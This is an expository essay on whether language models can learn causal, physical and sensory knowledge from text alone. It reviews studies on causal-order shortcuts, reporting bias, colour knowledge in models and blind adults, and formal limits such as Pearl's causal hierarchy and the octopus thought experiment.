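The model had learned which name came first in the sentence, regardless of whether the verb was "preceded" or "followed". It favored the same order when the test sentences did not mention causes, as in "event1 is related to event2". Versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters also relied on the order of the names.

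The shortcut has some basis in real text. Joshi and colleagues searched the Pile, a large collection of training text, for the words in 40 familiar causal relations, such as bacteria causing infections. When the words for cause and effect appeared within 50 characters of each other, the cause came first 61 per cent of the time.

Putting the events in the opposite order in a tenth of the training sentences was enough to make the model rely less on the shortcut. The researchers then mixed the two orders at random and tested what the smallest model could conclude from each kind of information:

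| Information in the passages | Correct conclusion | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X happened before Y | Y did not cause X | 77% | 50% |
| X and Y happened in different places | Neither caused the other | 84.5% | 33% |
| Without X, Y would not have happened | X caused Y | 29% | 33% |
| Without X, Y would still have happened | X did not cause Y | 53.5% | 50% |

The model could often rule causes out, but it could not use counterfactuals, which give the most direct information about causes. Larger models did better than chance on the last row but not on the one above it. The wording may have made the task harder, because some passages said that an event had "no other causes" besides X and would still have happened without X, which is confusing even for a human reader.

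Learning the order of events in time also led the models towards the post hoc fallacy, which is to infer that an earlier event caused a later one because it came first. With three options, models of every size made this inference more often than chance, and larger models made it more often than smaller ones. When asked only whether the earlier event caused the later one, the smallest model answered yes 71 per cent of the time. These answers were correct because the researchers tested pairs with a real causal link, but order in time alone did not justify them. The same tendency could contribute to the preference for causal order that Sagawa and Taguchi measured.

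Joshi and colleagues reduced the fallacy by adding sentences that stated, for some pairs of events, whether one caused the other. For the remaining pairs, the model then chose "neither" more often than a cause. These pairs were causally linked too, so the model had become more cautious without learning to find the causes.

The experiment is evidence that the models could not reliably infer unstated causes from text, at least in this form. But the models dated from 2023, received a short period of additional training, and had to judge each statement without reasoning through it first. The events also had labels like "event84" instead of descriptions, so the models could not use prior knowledge about them. Someone who reads that a shelf gave way and the plates fell can use what they know about shelves.

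### Causal meaning in ordinary words

Real verbs appear in much richer contexts. English-speaking children have to learn that "break" and "open" can describe causing a change, although nothing in their form marks these verbs as causal. In 2021, researchers tested how much of this meaning a learner could get from the surrounding words. They trained word2vec on what adults had said to 14 children, about 3.2 million words in total, and compared the embeddings of 23 causative verbs, including "break", "melt" and "open", with those of nine other verbs, including "like" and "say".

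When the embeddings were based on only one word on either side of each verb, those of the two groups were further apart than those of randomly chosen verbs. The researchers estimated a probability of about 97 per cent that this difference was real. Similar amounts of adult conversation and written English produced the separation only when the researchers added information about grammar, which did not improve the result for speech to small children. Adults talk to small children in repetitive patterns, such as "shall I open the lid?" and "shall I turn the page?", which probably makes the causative verbs easier to group.

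The comparison is less specific to causation than it sounds. Six of the nine other verbs describe perceiving, wanting, thinking or talking, so word2vec may have separated physical actions from mental ones. It also ignores the order of the words around a verb, so it could not have learned who broke what. In written text, neighbouring words alone were not enough, but words combined with grammar were. Language models learn mainly from writing and pick up a good deal of grammar, so they may be able to use this extra information.

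Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, examined a subtler causal distinction. People accept both "tigers are striped" and "cars have radios", but they think tigers have stripes because they are tigers, whereas radios are just common in cars. Both sentences have the same form, so some psychologists have argued that people cannot learn the distinction from associations and that it must be built into the mind.

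Hu and colleagues first had 84 people rate statements from −3 (completely false) to 3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" scored 2.9, and still scored 2.6 when the sentence began "Because they are airplanes". With the same opening, "Airplanes have passengers" fell from 1.8 to 0.6. The researchers used 208 such statements and also asked how common each property was. Properties that things have because of what they are also tend to be more common, so a model that had learned only frequency could appear to distinguish them from other properties.

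Six older language models, including BERT and GPT-2, represented "airplanes" as more similar to "have wings" than to "have passengers", but the difference between the two kinds of property largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for how common the properties were. With the same control, GPT-3.5's ratings barely distinguished the two kinds (p = 0.04), while GPT-4's distinguished them clearly (p < 0.00001). GPT-4's ratings also matched people's more closely from item to item, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and 0.21 to 0.28 for the older models.

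The comparison with the older models is not entirely fair, because the researchers scored those models on the similarity of their activations but asked the two newer models the same questions as the people. GPT-3.5 answered those questions too and barely succeeded, so the difference in method cannot explain all of GPT-4's advantage. GPT-4 also learned from images and human feedback, so Hu and colleagues go too far when they take its success as proof that language alone can teach the distinction in principle. Even if text can teach the distinction, this would show only that people need not be born with it. Writers who were born with it could still have put it into the text.

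### Matching outcomes to situations

Questions about wings and stripes concern permanent facts, but causal knowledge also includes knowing what changes. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,374 test items on 11 subjects, including materials, motion and social relations. Each item has two situations and two outcomes. For example, a piano is in front of Ali. If Ali turns left, the piano ends up on Ali's right, and if Ali turns right, it ends up on Ali's left. To get full marks, a model must give each outcome a higher probability after the situation that leads to it than after the other one, so rating one outcome as more likely in general is not enough.

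The best of 20 models scored 80 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. The models averaged 86 per cent on social interactions but only 62 per cent on spatial relations, where people scored 96 per cent. Changing the names and objects, which should make no difference, moved two models' scores by as much as 7 points. A method that adds up word2vec embeddings scored 39 per cent, presumably because the sums ignore word order and so cannot distinguish sentences that differ only in the order of two names.

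These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones do well on related questions. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested people and 46 language models on everyday scenarios based on the EWoK format. Some scenarios required them to resist an obvious association. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 87 per cent, while 142 people averaged 71 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 takes only text as input, but its developers also trained it on problems with checkable answers, so its score is encouraging for the learnability claim but does not show what a model can learn from ordinary descriptions of events alone.

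### Shared mistakes about motion

People made enough mistakes on Studdiford and Lupyan's questions that their errors can be compared with the models'. As in the billiard-ball example, shared errors are better evidence of where knowledge came from than correct answers are, because an accurate record of the world would not contain them. One possible source of these errors is an inherited way of thinking about motion.

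*Model Analysis* describes a common misconception about motion, that an object keeps moving only as long as a force acts on it. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when Wheeler and Scherr tested a chatbot on a standard physics questionnaire, its wrong answers often matched students' misconceptions. Zečević and colleagues found a similar mistake about weight in GPT-3, OPT and Luminous, which all answered that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. GPT-3 answered correctly when the prompt attributed this claim to most people and added "but in reality".

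Other errors look quite unlike human ones. *How understanding large language models can inform the use of ChatGPT* (2023) reports that ChatGPT sometimes said that a ball thrown straight up keeps rising after reaching its highest point, which hardly anyone who has thrown a ball would say.

The physics questionnaires in most earlier studies had been public for years, so models could have been trained on the questions and on discussions of the usual wrong answers. Tufino and colleagues therefore used 21 questions on relative motion that had never been online. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 89 per cent and GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode switched off, 73 per cent. The 267 first-year physics students averaged 62 per cent. The models' mistakes came mostly from misreading the drawings. On one question that about 84 per cent of students answered correctly, GPT-5.2 failed all 30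 times because it misread the drawing.

When a model was wrong, it usually chose the same wrong option each time, but the students' errors varied more. Part of this difference may come from the method, because asking one model a question 30 times is more like asking one student repeatedly than asking 30 students. Still, the results give little sign that these models share students' misconceptions about relative motion.

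Studdiford and Lupyan found much closer agreement between people and models in their everyday scenarios. Both tended to answer incorrectly when asked whether a wagon moves if Ali is in it and pushes on it. Both also had trouble recognizing that a bowl of soup on a table gets colder even if Ali turns on the stove, but they did much better when the soup was on the stove and got warmer. A painting north of Ali is still north of Ali after Ali turns around, but people and models got this wrong more often than the same question about a distant city. Ivanova and colleagues had already noticed people making this mistake with a bakery.

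Across question types, people's accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with the results of Gemma 4 12B, the model that matched them best. A second group of people tended to repeat their own errors when they saw the same question again, which suggests the errors were not just lapses of attention. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were more accurate but matched people's answers less well. As models improve, shared mistakes may therefore become harder to find in their answers, even if their training text still contains them.

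Studdiford and Lupyan also looked inside the models for the source of their agreement with people. They found some neurons that responded mainly to the particular things in a scenario, such as a painting or a city, and others that responded mainly to its abstract structure. Disturbing the first group reduced the agreement more than disturbing the second. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on matching patterns. The evidence about people is indirect, because researchers can't adjust human neurons in the same way and two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons.

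A model that merely copied what people write would also share their mistakes, and physics textbooks even spell out common misconceptions to correct them. Copying would give the same result whether the writers had inherited a mistaken belief, learned it from experience or heard it from someone else.

The wagon question shows that a model can make the same mistake as people even if nobody has written that mistake down. Few people have probably ever described pushing on a wagon from inside it, but writers often accurately describe people moving a wagon by pushing it from outside. A model that extends those descriptions to someone sitting in the wagon will get the answer wrong, and so will a person who does the same with memories of pushing things.

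## What writers leave out, and what people learn without seeing

People write about pushing wagons, but they have almost no reason to mention that an untouched wagon stays where it is, because readers already know. *Reporting bias* is the mismatch between how often things happen or are true and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text to show how large this mismatch can be. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. "Won the race" appeared six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time".

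Crashes show the same distortion. The table compares US figures for 2006 with the number of times each kind of crash came up on the web:

| | Miles travelled per crash | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle | 122,000 | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Car | 388,000 | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Plane | 79.7 million | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The web pages also covered crashes from other years and countries, so only the comparison between the rows is very informative. On that basis, a plane crash got about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash.

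Part of the explanation is that speakers give as much information as their listeners need and no more, a principle the philosopher Paul Grice set out in 1975. People rarely mention that a man has two legs, for example. Writers also pick subjects that interest people, which is why they mention murders so often. A learner that treats text as a fair sample of the world will therefore make strange mistakes. Cyc, a hand-built collection of everyday knowledge, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it contained only famous people from that period.

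### Is the oldest knowledge the least stated?

Gordon and Van Durme list some facts that readers need but writers rarely state. An object can't be in two places at once, solid things tend to keep their shape, and nobody can grab something that is out of reach. They suggest that people leave such facts out because knowledge of them is innate, or because children learn them by handling things before they can talk.

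This is a problem for the origin claim. Facts about solid objects are close to infants' core knowledge, so writers may be least likely to state some of the facts that are the best candidates for an evolved understanding of physics. Knowledge of how to balance and grasp may be even harder to find in text, because people can't describe most of what they do when they slip on ice or pick up an egg. Text might therefore contain the most information about what is new, local or disputed, which people mostly have to learn.

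But readers can sometimes infer unstated facts from what writers do say. Someone who says "Both my legs hurt" takes it for granted that people have two legs. "I hadn't slept in days" is worth saying only if people normally sleep every day, and "The tree had no branches" only if most trees have some. Gordon and Van Durme recommend looking for common knowledge in sentences like these. Forbes and Choi later did something similar, using verbs to infer the relative sizes of objects.

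Another of their examples is "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break". The word "but" shows that the writer expected the glass to break. Unlike a weather station's log, such sentences directly record human expectations, though they can't show whether the writer inherited an expectation or learned it. People also write them only about expectations that sometimes fail. Glasses do survive falls, but outside fiction nobody has needed to write that a cup sank through a table. A learner would have to infer that tables support cups from what writers take for granted, as when someone leaves a cup on a table and comes back for it an hour later.

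### Green bananas

Colour is a convenient test of whether language models repeat the bias or correct for it, because people can easily say what colour things usually are. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers how often each of 521 common objects has each of 11 colours, and compared the answers with phrase counts from Google Books. On average, writers put a colour word before the object's name 5.6 per cent of the time for objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3 per cent of the time for objects that come in any colour, such as shirts and cars.

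When writers do mention a colour, it is often the unusual one. "Green banana" is about 4.3 times as common in the books as "yellow banana". The ratio in text is the product of two others:

green ÷ yellow in text = (green ÷ yellow among bananas) × (chance of mentioning green ÷ chance of mentioning yellow)

If one banana in ten is green, the ratio of green to yellow bananas is 1/9, so writers must be about 39 times as likely to mention a banana's color when it is green as when it is yellow. A learner could divide the ratio of phrase counts by this factor to recover the true ratio, but the factor differs from one object to another and can't be calculated from the phrase counts alone.

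Early language models did not correct for the bias. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) reports that when Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi repeated Gordon and Van Durme's tests on language models in 2020, the models overestimated rare events and actions. For colours, Shwartz and Choi took the correct answers from phrases in Wikipedia, which has the same bias, so Paik and colleagues used people's answers instead. For objects with one typical colour, the predictions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT had an average correlation of 0.63 with the phrase counts but only 0.40 with people's answers.

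Paik and colleagues also trained small networks to predict objects' colours from the models' activations. For new objects, predictions from CLIP, which learns to match images with text, correlated at 0.64 with people's answers, compared with 0.54 for GPT-2 and 0.55 for RoBERTa. They concluded that training on text alone is inherently limited.

Larger models soon cast doubt on that conclusion, at least for colour. The table shows how often each method named the right colour for the 198 objects that have only one:

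| | Parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase counts | – | 44% |
| RoBERTa | 335 million | 43% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 40% |
| GPT-3 | about 350 million | 20% |
| GPT-3 | about 1.3 billion | 32% |
| GPT-3 | about 6.7 billion | 54% |
| GPT-3 | about 175 billion | 82% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 53% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 73% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 81% |

Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3 and PaLM five worked examples before testing them. Without the examples, the largest versions scored 71 and 53 per cent respectively. Across all 521 objects, the correlation between PaLM's answers and people's rose from 0.53 to 0.66 as the model grew, while the correlation between its answers and the phrase counts fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60.

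Both models learned from text, so text must contain the usual colours of most of these objects, even though the word in front of an object's name is a poor guide to them. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may learn the colours from longer passages, or may learn that writers seldom use words such as "most" with unusual colours. The models' results support both the content claim and the learnability claim. But colour is an easy case, because writers of picture books and field guides have a reason to say that bananas are yellow, while hardly anyone has a reason to describe how fingers adjust to a slippery cup.

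### Blind adults and the look of animals

People blind from birth also have to learn about colours without seeing them. John Locke thought that a blind person who heard that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to be a texture. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested what people blind from birth know about how animals look. They gave 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults the names of common animals, in Braille or in print. Another 35 sighted people did some of the tasks online.

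The participants ranked animals by size and by height, and sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They also picked the odd one out by shape from sets of three, and decided whether each animal had skin, fur, feathers or scales. The average rankings of the blind and sighted groups were nearly identical, although blind individuals varied more. For the sorting tasks, Kim and colleagues also calculated how briefly and consistently sighted people described their piles:

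| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description (higher is easier) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, but they should have done best on it if they learned what animals look like by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. For example, someone who knows that flamingos are birds can infer that they have feathers, but not that they are pink.

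The errors fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Asked whether a parrot, a giraffe or an ostrich had the most different shape, 65 per cent of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63 per cent of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Inference sometimes gave more accurate answers than sight. More than half of the blind participants said sharks have scales, compared with a fifth of the sighted. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

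The argument about colour assumes that people often mention what they can easily describe. *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors* (Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis, 2019) tested this assumption in 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the 30 animals, the colour that speakers mentioned most was not the typical one ("white elephant" was more common than "gray elephant"). Only a quarter of colour descriptions gave the typical colour. Someone who learned from these descriptions would also do badly on colour, so blind people's poor results do not rule out learning from descriptions. Ostarek and colleagues add that blind people have to learn which animals are birds, probably from language.

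People can also know an object's colour without using it to categorise the object. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting these foods into groups.

### How much of this word counts can explain

In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, a reply to Kim and colleagues, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan argued that word statistics could supply much of the knowledge without any reasoning about kinds. They measured how similar the 30 animals' names were in static word embeddings. The similarities correlated with how both blind and sighted people had sorted the animals by shape, texture and colour, although the embeddings contained much less information about colour than about shape. The similarities also partly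 matched the animals' evolutionary relationships, so a blind person could learn even the categories from patterns of word use.

The embeddings did fairly well on verbs for kinds of light, such as "twinkle", "flare" and "sparkle". Their similarity scores correlated at 0.63 with blind people's judgements and at 0.59 with sighted people's. The two groups' judgements correlated much more closely with each other, at 0.90.

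Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) responded in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*. They agreed that language is probably a key source of this knowledge, but noted that on every dimension, blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than with the embeddings. The embeddings also led to errors that people never make, such as giving goldfish feathers. Kim and colleagues think blind people are more likely to learn from language what kind of animal a lion is, and infer from this that it has fur, than to track how often "lion" and "fur" appear in similar contexts.

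Both sides therefore accept that language carries information about appearance, but they disagree about how people extract it. The goldfish error reveals more about static embeddings than about text, since a stronger learner might avoid it. Results from blind participants cannot show that text alone is enough, because these participants can also stroke a dog and hear a pigeon's wings, and they have human brains. People in every culture sort animals into kinds and use those kinds to guess at hidden properties. If that habit is partly inherited, blind people may recover facts from language that a learner without it would miss.

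*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* suggests that touch does make a difference. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too big to handle, but equally often for things they could pick up. Culture also matters. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* notes that sighted people in industrial societies rely heavily on looks when they compare living things, whereas experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on behavior and habitat. Some of the disagreement between blind and sighted people may therefore reflect how little city dwellers know about animals apart from their looks.

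### Why fairy-tale books are colourful

Blind people can also infer an object's colour scheme from what the object is for. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 adults blind from birth and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 artefacts was likely to have. The artefacts came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. In each pair, having many colours would help the first object serve its purpose but not the second.

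Individual blind people's estimates correlated at 0.59 on average with those of a reference group of 40 sighted people, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Separate ratings of how much colour helps each object's function predicted both groups' estimates almost equally well (0.82 for blind people, 0.84 for sighted). When asked about the fairy-tale book, a blind participant said that colours grab a child's attention, while a sighted one mentioned the books at home. The blind participants seem to have worked out how things look by understanding why people make them that way, which is causal knowledge about culture rather than inherited knowledge of physics.

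GPT-4 also gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them, and its estimates had an average correlation of about 0.5 with individual people's. Within pairs, the differences it predicted matched those of blind people (0.60) but not clearly those of sighted people (0.23), as one might expect if GPT-4 and blind people had both learned mainly from language. Hauptman and colleagues describe this version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, but other researchers treat its model family as trained on images, so the result is uncertain evidence that such knowledge can be learned from text alone. GPT-4's explanations, such as one for the manual's colours that began "Most I've seen", do not help much either.

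Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025) note in *Learning about color from language* that many people blind from birth associate red with heat and blue with cold, much as sighted people do.

### Smell, taste and the use of the body

Animals and colours are a small part of what people learn through their senses. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from four language models. The ratings covered six senses, actions with five parts of the body, and seven general qualities, such as how pleasant something is or how easy it is to imagine. For example, people and models rated how much a person experiences a flower by smelling it.

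Xu and colleagues tested whether each model agreed with individual people less well than people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of qualities for which they found no evidence that it did:

| | General qualities (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The models did worst on the senses and on movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that people write about movement less often, which is what we would expect from reporting bias for skills that everyone has. This strengthens the worry that text leaves out much of what evolution gave people. But the ratings measure how strongly people connect a word with a part of the body, so a model could do badly on them and still predict that a cup will fall when a hand lets go of it.

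GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as language, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on language. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for the qualities that people's ratings link to vision, such as how easily people can imagine something. The strength of that link accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across the 18 qualities, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

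Images probably helped, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in other ways too, and the companies have not published enough detail to separate the causes. On a standardised measure of how far a model's agreement with people falls short of people's agreement with one another, the gap for taste shrank from 2.79 for GPT-3.5 to 0.05 for GPT-4. Images are unlikely to explain all of that improvement, because people's ratings of taste are almost unrelated to their ratings of vision, and Gemini, which was also trained on images, had a gap of 5.03 for taste.

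Models may also contain more of this information than their ratings show. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a recent study in which models performed substantially better after further training on some of the human ratings. If the gains extend to words outside that training, the models probably already had much of the information and had to learn how people use the scale.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) offers similar evidence. The study asked 21 models to list the properties of abstract concepts, which some psychologists believe people understand partly through bodily and emotional experience. The models' lists differed from people's by a large and consistent margin. But the researchers also found features related to such experience in the activations of two Gemma 3 models, so the models may represent it without mentioning it the way people do.

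### Reading first and seeing later

Another way to find out what a network has learned from text is to train it on images afterwards. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) reports more than 100 controlled experiments that did this, with models of five sizes. The researchers trained language models on different mixtures of text, connected them to a component that turns images into inputs a language model can process, and trained the combined systems on images and text. They then compared the results to see which kinds of writing had best prepared the models to learn from images.

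They found that training on text prepares a model separately for perceiving what is in an image and for reasoning about it. The reasoning ability came mainly from code, mathematics and academic writing, and it improved steadily as training scaled up.

This is good evidence that a network can learn something useful for vision before it is trained on any images. It gives less support to the claim that this knowledge is inherited from evolution. If text prepared networks for vision mainly by passing on people's inherited understanding of objects, then stories and everyday descriptions should have contributed most to reasoning about what a picture shows. Code and mathematics are recent cultural inventions that contain little information about how solid things behave. If training on code and mathematics improves a network's reasoning about pictures, the network has probably learned a general skill,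 such as following several steps or keeping track of how parts relate.

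## What can be proved about learning the world from text alone

Experiments on particular models cannot show whether a failure comes from the model, from too little text or from a limit on what any text could teach. Mathematical proofs can sometimes settle this, but only for worlds and languages much simpler than real ones. The most general result applies to observation of any kind, and an example with two variables shows how it works.

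### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose that someone notes every evening at six whether a dog is barking and whether the neighbour is at the door. Each is true on half of the evenings, and they go together 90 per cent of the time:

| | Neighbour at the door | No neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Dog barking | 45% | 5% |
| Dog quiet | 5% | 45% |

The barking may bring the neighbour round. In that case, the dog barks at random on half of the evenings, and the neighbour comes on 90 per cent of those evenings and 10 per cent of the others. Or the neighbour may make the dog bark. In that case, the neighbour comes at random on half of the evenings, and the dog barks on 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. Both worlds produce the same table, so we cannot tell them apart however many records we have.

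An experiment would show whether the barking brings the neighbour or the neighbour causes the barking. If barking brings the neighbour, making the dog bark will bring the neighbour with probability 0.9. If the neighbour causes the barking, the probability that the neighbour appears stays at 0.5, because setting off the dog does not affect the neighbour. Noting which came first would help, but it would not rule out a common cause, such as a delivery van that disturbs the dog and then the neighbour.

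Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues prove a general version of this in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020). They use structural causal models, in which hidden factors can affect several variables at once. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they arrange the same three kinds of question that CLadder tests in layers, from seeing to doing to imagining what would otherwise have happened.

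Their *causal hierarchy theorem* states that, for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of a lower layer leaves some questions at a higher layer open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The gap between seeing and doing has no exceptions, since for any model, another one fits all the same observations but gives a different answer about some intervention. For example, when some variables depend on others, a single hidden factor could produce the same observations, and then changing one variable would never affect the rest.

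The theorem assumes finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values, and no causal loops. It assumes nothing about how the causes work. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) use different mathematics to reach a similar conclusion, that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a "meager" (topologically negligible) set of models.

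Observation can reveal more about causes when combined with assumptions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that causal inference requires assumptions beyond those needed to study associations. Suppose that rain and the use of a garden sprinkler are unrelated to each other, but each is associated with a wet lawn. If the wet lawn caused both, they would normally be related. If we assume that causal effects don't happen to cancel out exactly, we can therefore reject that explanation without turning the sprinkler on or off. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem does not rule out inferences like this.

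Evolution could have supplied such assumptions. An animal born with suitable expectations about causes would learn more from watching than an observer without them. But animals can also test causes by acting and seeing what happens, so the theorem does not show that they need to inherit anything about causes.

### Reports of what people did

Text contains more than passive observations. Writers constantly describe interventions, as in "She flipped the switch and the light came on", and they also publish experiments, give instructions and state causes outright. By the theorem, a learner needs information from the same layer as the question or a higher one, and sentences like these can provide it. So the theorem does not refute the learnability claim, but this reply works only if the reports are truthful and varied enough.

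Reporting bias can hide a causal difference even when every sentence in the text is true. Suppose that barking has no effect on the neighbour, and that many people test this by making the dog bark. The neighbour appears in half of the tests. If writers are nine times as likely to mention an appearance as a non-appearance, 90 per cent of the written reports will describe an appearance. The proportion would be the same if barking did bring the neighbour, so that he appeared in 90 per cent of the tests, and writers reported every test. To distinguish the two cases, a learner would need other text, such as a complete record of the tests or an explanation of why people tell some stories more than others.

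An example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows why variety matters. A quarter of the patients with a certain disease have a natural resistance to it. High blood pressure occurs only in resistant patients, and doctors usually give a drug to patients who have it. The drug saves resistant patients but kills the rest:

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Survival when doctors choose whom to treat | 74% | 32% |
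| Survival if everyone received the same treatment | 25% | 40% |

A sentence such as "The doctor gave her the drug and she survived" truthfully reports an action. But a learner that treated thousands of such sentences as experiments would conclude that the drug is good for patients in general, when giving it to everyone would cause deaths. The mistake arises because doctors decide who gets the drug based on the patient's condition. A learner that knew how the doctors decided could correct it using case notes that included blood pressure. Everyday actions raise the same problem, because people mostly push things they expect to move and flip switches they expect to work.

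People also write about what would have happened, as in "If I had left earlier, I would have caught the train". No experiment can rerun the event, so the sentence expresses the writer's causal assumptions as well as what they saw.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

Some critics doubt that a learner could use such reports at all. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that the form of language alone cannot teach its meaning, and they illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies. It then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place.

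The octopus can make convincing small talk. But when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help because it does not know what sticks or bears are. Bender and Koller argue that more eavesdropping would not solve the problem, because people keep finding new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies.

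They add two cases that don't involve conversation. In the first, a system reads all the Java programs on a public website, but never sees their inputs or outputs, and then has to run one. In the second, a system reads English and looks at photographs that aren't paired with text, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

The photograph example is the most convincing, since counting the dogs requires linking a word to an image. This is referential competence, which the learnability claim mostly does not require. The bear example is less convincing because a learner need not memorise replies. It could combine information about sticks, sharp points and frightened animals, and a model trained on a large part of the web gets far more text about these than the octopus could from two people. GPT-4o's suggestion of carrying water in a swimming cap is such a combination, although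 GPT-4o also learned from images.

Bender and Koller accept that language models learn some useful reflection of meaning in linguistic form. If this reflection includes what usually follows from what, that may be enough to support the learnability claim.

### What assertions can teach

Bender and Koller discuss a gap in the Java example. Programmers write tests into their code. A program might set x to 3 and then assert that x equals 3. Programmers want their tests to pass, so the assertion is good evidence of what the code does. They reply that somebody would first have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret tests.

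Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked whether assertions would be enough to learn meaning even under ideal conditions. Their learner can query whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. It always gets the right answer, whereas real text offers only people's general tendency to say what they believe is true. The learner must use the answers to build a representation of each expression, so that the representations show, without further queries, whether two expressions have the same value in any context where both make sense.

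The learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it appears. It lists all possible strings of symbols in a fixed order and represents each expression by the position of the first string with the same value. In a language of sums, "2+6", "4+4" and "8" all get the same position, so the learner represents them as equal even though nothing has connected them to objects such as eight apples.

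The learner can fail when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages that differ only in a secret number, which may be infinite. Each program checks whether a particular finite number is smaller than the secret one. Suppose the learner asks about 1, 10 and 1,000, and the answer is yes each time. The secret number could be infinite or 1,001. The learner builds the same representation in both cases because it has received the same answers, but the right answer for 1,001 is yes in the first case and no in the second. However many questions the learner asks, some finite secret number would give the same answers as an infinite one.

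This proof sets a severe standard, because the learner knows nothing about the secret number in advance and may not make a single error, however large the numbers become. If the number were known to be at most one million, the learner could find it in about 20 questions by halving the range each time. Someone who ran the programs and watched the results, instead of reading about them, would get the same yes-or-no answers and have the same doubt, unless they could look up the secret number. The proof shows that finite evidence may not settle infinitely many cases, whether that evidence comes from text or from observation.

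Ordinary language is harder in other ways. The meaning of "that" can depend on what the speaker is pointing at, and writers make mistakes and tell lies. Merrill and colleagues suspect that their negative result extends to natural language, but state that they have not proved anything about it. Potts, Icard and colleagues, in their part of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), found no definitive reason to think that future models could not understand language, but also no guarantee that they could.

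### Compression and hidden causes

The main positive argument starts from the connection between predicting text and compressing it. A model's loss on a word, with logarithms to base 2, is about the number of bits a program needs to store that word using the model's predictions, so better predictions make smaller files. Millière and Buckner draw on this connection when they discuss *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022). They suggest that the most efficient description of a large body of text may include the hidden variables that produced it, such as the writers' beliefs.

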